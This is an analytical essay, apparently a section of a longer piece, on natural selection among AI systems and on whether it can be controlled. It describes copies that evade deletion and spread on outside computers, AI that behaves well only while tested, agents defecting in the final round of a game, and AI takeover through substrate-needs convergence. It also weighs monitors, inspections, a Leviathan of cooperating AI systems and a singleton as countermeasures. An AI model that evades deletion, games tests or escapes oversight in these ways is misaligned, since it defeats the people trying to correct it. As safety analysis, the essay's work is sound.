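Copies don't need to know about each other to make the same choice. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city. When players were rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of one model agreed 72% of the time on average, and two people 31%. When players were rewarded for giving different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time, and people 4%. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect on its success.

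Blocking messages between copies would therefore not stop them from settling on the same price or the same moment to act. But copies would be bad at dividing up a job without help. If hundreds of copies had to search a database and each chose where to start, many would probably choose the same place. An operator can solve this by assigning them different parts, which also keeps the operator in charge.

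Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, found a related trade-off in 276 pairs of open models, including 23 that paired a model with itself. They measured how similarly the models in each pair represent the same texts internally. In a game where one player guesses a word from the other's hint, the most similar pairs got about 66% more words right than the least similar ones. But similar pairs tended to write stories and poems that were less original. A group of copies may cooperate well but generate few new variants for selection to act on.

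How much copies cooperate also depends on the model being copied. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A large group of GPT-5 Nano copies would probably keep defecting against each other, however closely related they were.

In games of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Both models played against simple fixed programs, not copies. Still, the difference matters for Shulman's short-lived workers, because a copy that is about to be deleted is in its last round and has no reason to cooperate if it does so only to keep a good reputation.

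*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that competition between groups, combined with repeated games, can increase cooperation among language model agents, although the effect varied by model. In this case, existing agents responded to rivalry. Selection between groups would also require some groups to leave more descendants than others.

### When a group becomes a unit of selection

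Groups can leave descendants. Single cells, for example, gave rise to bodies, in which most cells no longer reproduce independently. Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that a group becomes a new evolutionary individual when the group itself meets Lewontin's conditions. Whole groups must produce new groups that resemble them, so cooperation within the group is not enough.

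The team that searches DNA databases would meet these conditions only if its operator copied whole teams. Suppose the operator saved each team's division of labour, instructions and shared notes, then used those of the most successful teams to start new ones. Selection would then act on features of whole teams, such as how members check each other's work. If the operator instead started every team from scratch with the same model, only the model and the operator's methods could spread.

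A group also has to stop its members from multiplying at its expense. Rainey describes transmissible cancers, which began as cells in one animal, escaped its control and now spread between animals as lineages of their own. They occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. The equivalent in a superorganism would be a copy that avoids deletion and reproduces for itself. Restarting members from a saved file removes the changes that cause this inside the group, but it doesn't affect copies that have moved to computers the group doesn't control.

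Companies could become units of selection too. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. They could if they stored their routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in AI systems that others could copy. Each copy could recruit new people and build a company much like the first. Competition would favour the combinations of people and AI that produced the most descendants. Rainey expects such companies to keep employees who follow the AI systems' routines.

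People might not stay in charge of such combinations with AI. Rainey compares them to the ancient partnership of two microbes that produced complex cells. One microbe became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey calls this analysis speculative. Companies would probably reproduce slowly at first. If each company founded new ones only once a year, even a type with a 10% advantage would take about a century to spread. Companies that needed few people and little equipment could copy themselves much more often.

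## Could selection among AI systems be stopped or steered?

Rainey's self-copying companies would evolve only if they differed, passed on their differences and multiplied at different rates because of them. Removing any one of these conditions would stop selection. Selection doesn't require competition for resources, but competition often makes the conditions hard to remove, because a company that gives up a useful kind of variation or inheritance may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

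### Limiting variation and inheritance

The simplest way to remove variation is to run exact copies of a single approved model. Exact copying and encrypted instructions already prevent accidental changes, so a government would mainly have to stop people from making deliberate ones. That would be hard for models with open weights, because nobody can recall files that people have downloaded. Another drawback is that fixing a weakness shared by all the copies would require creating a new variant.

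Operators could instead let agents change but keep them from passing the changes on, by deleting an agent's memory after each job and starting the next job from the original file. This kept the share of B's constant in the earlier example. But the agents would lose everything they had learned, and a competitor whose agents kept their memories would probably do better work.

As a compromise, people could decide which notes agents pass on. If 1,000 agents each write ten notes a day and a reviewer needs one minute per note, a company would need about 21 reviewers working eight hours a day. Many companies could afford that, but the reviewers would have to recognise a harmful note within a minute, and a competitor without reviewers would still have lower costs.

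### Making harmful traits a disadvantage

People can also let AI systems vary and inherit traits, but change which ones leave the most copies. Breeding under human control works this way, as do objective tests that a system has to pass before anyone copies it. Such controls don't have to be perfect. If careless agents leave 5% more copies per round than careful ones, inspectors can cancel that advantage by finding and deleting just under 5% of the careless agents each round. Deleting 3% only slows their spread, while deleting 6% shrinks them from half the population to 1% in about 350 rounds. But careless agents that the inspectors can't recognise keep their whole advantage, so the inspectors have to keep improving.

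Hendrycks proposes several remedies and expects none of them to be enough on its own. One is to give AI systems better motives, which is hard because rewards often encourage the wrong thing. He tells of a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog then pushed several more children in and rescued them before people realised what it was doing.

Hendrycks suggests using a "moral parliament" to keep an AI system from taking any single aim too far. In this simulated debate, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. For example, delegates who would replace people with happier machines might compromise with delegates who think killing people is always wrong, and agree to keep people alive and make them as happy as possible.

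An agent with such a parliament would turn down some profitable work, so it might lose to less scrupulous agents. Hendrycks himself expects that if AI systems can edit their own values, those that value only their own spread will win, which he calls fitness convergence. Good motives would therefore survive competition only if neither agents nor owners could remove them, or if removing them led to penalties or lost customers.

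Hendrycks also proposes an artificial conscience, a separate program that examines the actions an agent is considering and blocks the unacceptable ones. It works even when nobody is watching, but an owner who controls the software can delete it. It would be more likely to last if someone else ran it. If a bank checked every payment that agents requested, for example, an agent without its own conscience would have no advantage at that bank.

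An AI system could behave well only while it is being tested. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars polluted less during emissions tests than on the road. He therefore also recommends tools that inspect an AI system's internal workings, and hopes that several imperfect safeguards will be strong together. If three checks each miss one dangerous agent in ten, and they fail independently, only one dangerous agent in a thousand will get past all three. Over time, though, selection would weaken this protection, as it would weaken repeated clean-ups of rogue agents.

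### Removing the competition

Rules that bind every competitor remove the disadvantage of being careful. Hendrycks calls for regulation and international agreements, and points out that rival countries have limited nuclear weapons. Each party to an AI agreement would gain by cheating while the others complied, so the agreement would last only if the others could detect cheating. A large data centre is much easier to find than an altered model file on a laptop.

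Hendrycks also proposes a "Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems that would join with people to stop any one system from seizing power. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and the idea from human society, where weaker individuals have often banded together against would-be tyrants. Hendrycks notes that a Leviathan works only while no single system is stronger than all the others combined. Among 100 equally strong systems, one that grew 10% a year faster than the others would match the other 99 combined after about 48 years. The Leviathan would therefore have to restrain fast-growing systems early, when they might still look harmless.

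A Leviathan might also turn against people. Hendrycks suggests making AI systems dependent on human well-being, but admits that evolution would push against this because the systems could work more efficiently without people. A Leviathan that reliably punished defectors could probably survive competition among its members. Its concern for people is less secure, since the members would lose nothing if they all abandoned that concern together.

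Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) goes further, describing two ways in which free competition among uploads or other artificial minds could remove everything people value, even as technology kept advancing. In the first, minds that only work outcompete those that make time for music, friendship or play. People may enjoy these activities because they helped our ancestors survive and find mates, but the activities might give no advantage in an economy of artificial minds. In the second, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but no conscious being is left to benefit from it.

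Individuals can't stop this selection by refusing to take part, because less reluctant competitors will replace them. A single country that restricted such competition could fall behind the others. Bostrom concludes that if the most competitive forms of life turn out to be worthless, the only reliable protection is a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent rivals and enforce its rules. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could let its subjects compete and use taxes and subsidies to change which ways of living succeed.

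For example, minds that reinvest everything might grow their wealth by 5% a year, while minds that spend some of their income on enjoyment grow theirs by 4.5%. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the first has 99% of the total after about 960 years. A tax that reduced the first group's growth to 4.5% would keep the shares equal, but minds in any region that didn't collect the tax would outgrow everyone else.

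The same example shows that a group can lose a competition without going extinct. Even without the tax, the slower group's wealth would double about every 16 years. The group would be in danger only if the faster group took its property or bid up the price of something it needed. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest in an economy like Hanson's, where earnings barely cover running costs, so a mind that spends anything on enjoyment can't pay them.

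A singleton able to control evolution could also oppress everyone in its territory, with no rival to overthrow it or take in people who flee. Its rules might also be wrong. Someone would have to decide which ways of life to tax, and Hendrycks points out that AI systems built in the 1960s would have adopted the racism and sexism of that time. People in a world of competing states can at least see when other rules work better.

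Good rules might also decay. A singleton needs officials or AI systems to enforce its rules, and some may be stricter than others. If the lenient ones get more resources and train more successors, enforcement will weaken even though the singleton has no outside competitor.

### Selection inside a single system

Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates the research programme AI Safety Camp, and the systems theorist Forrest Landry think that selection of this kind would defeat any attempt at control. They call their theory substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material an AI system consists of. It applies only to AI that maintains itself without people, which means that it also runs the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. Ellen set out the argument in *The Control Problem* (2023) and credits Landry with the technical reasoning. In outline, it goes like this:

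1. Hardware wears out, so the AI has to keep making new parts. It also has to keep learning, because its surroundings change. Both processes create new variants of its parts and code.
2. All parts and code have physical effects, and some of these effects influence which parts and code last or get copied.
3. No control system can detect, predict and correct all these effects.
4. Variants that help to maintain and spread the machinery therefore become more common, whatever goals the AI started with.
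5. Machinery needs different conditions from living things, so the variants eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for us.

Even an AI without rivals consists of many components, and selection can act on them. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the theory in nine steps, compares the harmful variants to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses. *The convergent dynamic we missed* uses the example of *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats approach the smell of cat urine. The parasite then reproduces in the cats that eat them. A rat is far more capable than the parasite but doesn't notice what is happening to it. Variants in an AI could be even harder to remove, because many would help the machinery they were part of.

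Landry estimates that such selection would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Biological evolution was much slower, but machines can copy code almost instantly and make new hardware within days to months. Ellen adds that energy use by human technology has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years, and that another 400 years of such growth would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead. This is a good reason to expect the growth to stop, but it doesn't show how fast an AI's components would evolve.

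### Does incomplete control have to fail?

Hardware wears out, and code has effects nobody foresees. Ellen and Landry are also right that having only one AI system doesn't rule out selection among its parts. The disputed claim is that, to keep its original goals, an AI would need more control than any system can have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves out the proof of this claim and argues only that the theory is plausible. When a reader asked in the comments where to find the proof, Ellen replied that people would first have to understand the premises and the overall shape of the argument.

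Another reader objected that small errors don't have to add up to disaster. Engineers run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and they can add backups or stay well below a system's limits. Ellen agrees that this works for flipped bits, which a computer can correct by comparing them with other copies. If each of three copies of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is only about three in a trillion. But comparing stored copies can't show whether something the AI has just learned is a mistake.

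A defender of the theory cited a Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite the company's checks, because small oversights had combined in a way nobody expected. No one died, and inspections of other aircraft followed. The accident shows that control is incomplete, but also that people can correct an error after it has caused damage.

Incomplete control can keep harmful variants rare. For example, one part in 10,000 might turn into a harmful variant in each cycle of replacement, and these variants might multiply 1% faster than normal parts. If inspections removed 2% of them per cycle, their share would settle at about 1%.

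*The convergent dynamic we missed* anticipates this reply and argues that correction leaves behind the variants that escape detection. If a variant that inspections never catch starts as one part in a million and keeps a 1% advantage per cycle, it will make up half of all parts after about 1,390 cycles. At one cycle a month, that takes 116 years, well within Landry's estimate of 500 years. With an advantage of 0.01%, it takes about 11,500 years. Nobody has measured such advantages, because no self-sufficient AI exists, so Landry's estimate is little more than a guess.

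The variant would also have to remain undetected while it made the planet uninhabitable. An AI that wanted people to survive could monitor the air, the water and people's health, and shut down factories when something got worse, without having to trace every effect of every component. *The convergent dynamic we missed* objects that there are countless subtler conditions besides temperature and pressure. Some harm does take a long time to recognise. People burned leaded petrol for decades before they banned it, but a superintelligent AI should be able to find such a problem sooner.

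*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that prediction may fail because the world resembles three bodies orbiting each other, where tiny forecast errors grow exponentially. But control doesn't always require long forecasts. The James Webb Space Telescope circles a point in space where small deviations also grow exponentially, and its operators keep it there by correcting its course every few weeks.

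### How long would control have to last?

A further reply is that almost anything possible will happen given unlimited time, so it matters whether control would fail within centuries or only after the Sun has died. *Designing for perpetual control* argues that people who care about the very long term are in effect asking for control that lasts forever. If control has a 1% chance of failing every century, it will almost certainly fail eventually. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every century because the AI keeps improving its safeguards, the total chance of failure stays below 2%, however long the AI runs. Ellen and Landry instead expect control to get harder as the AI grows and learns. This is plausible for a system that keeps expanding, though an AI could choose to stay small enough to control.

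Such an AI would need a value that limited its own spread. In an exchange under *The Control Problem*, a critic gave the example of cows in India, which many people could eat but have refused to for a very long time. If a human culture can keep up such restraint for many generations, a more capable AI civilisation might do so even on geological timescales. The machines would also have the rest of the solar system to work with.

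Ellen answered that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that people need nearly the same environment as cows but not as machines. Some machines might leave the Earth, but others would stay, and nearly all of them would have to show restraint for people to survive. This point is fair if restraint is voluntary. If most machines also stopped those that didn't show restraint, a few offenders would not be enough to destroy the biosphere. Hendrycks's Leviathan and Bostrom's singleton both rely on this kind of enforcement, and Ellen's answer doesn't show that it must fail.

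A comment on *Designing for perpetual control* objects that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same reasoning seems to imply that we can't control ourselves either. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* partly answers this by arguing that people who ruin their environment endanger themselves, which gives them a reason to stop, while machines could survive on a planet without life. An AI would therefore lack one of our reasons for restraint, but it could still have others, including a direct concern for people.

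*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it. A total ban follows only if control is certain to fail, which nobody has shown. A more modest reason for caution is that the theory applies only once machines can mine, manufacture and repair everything they need. Until then, they depend on people for spare parts, which people can withhold from any system that has begun to change dangerously.
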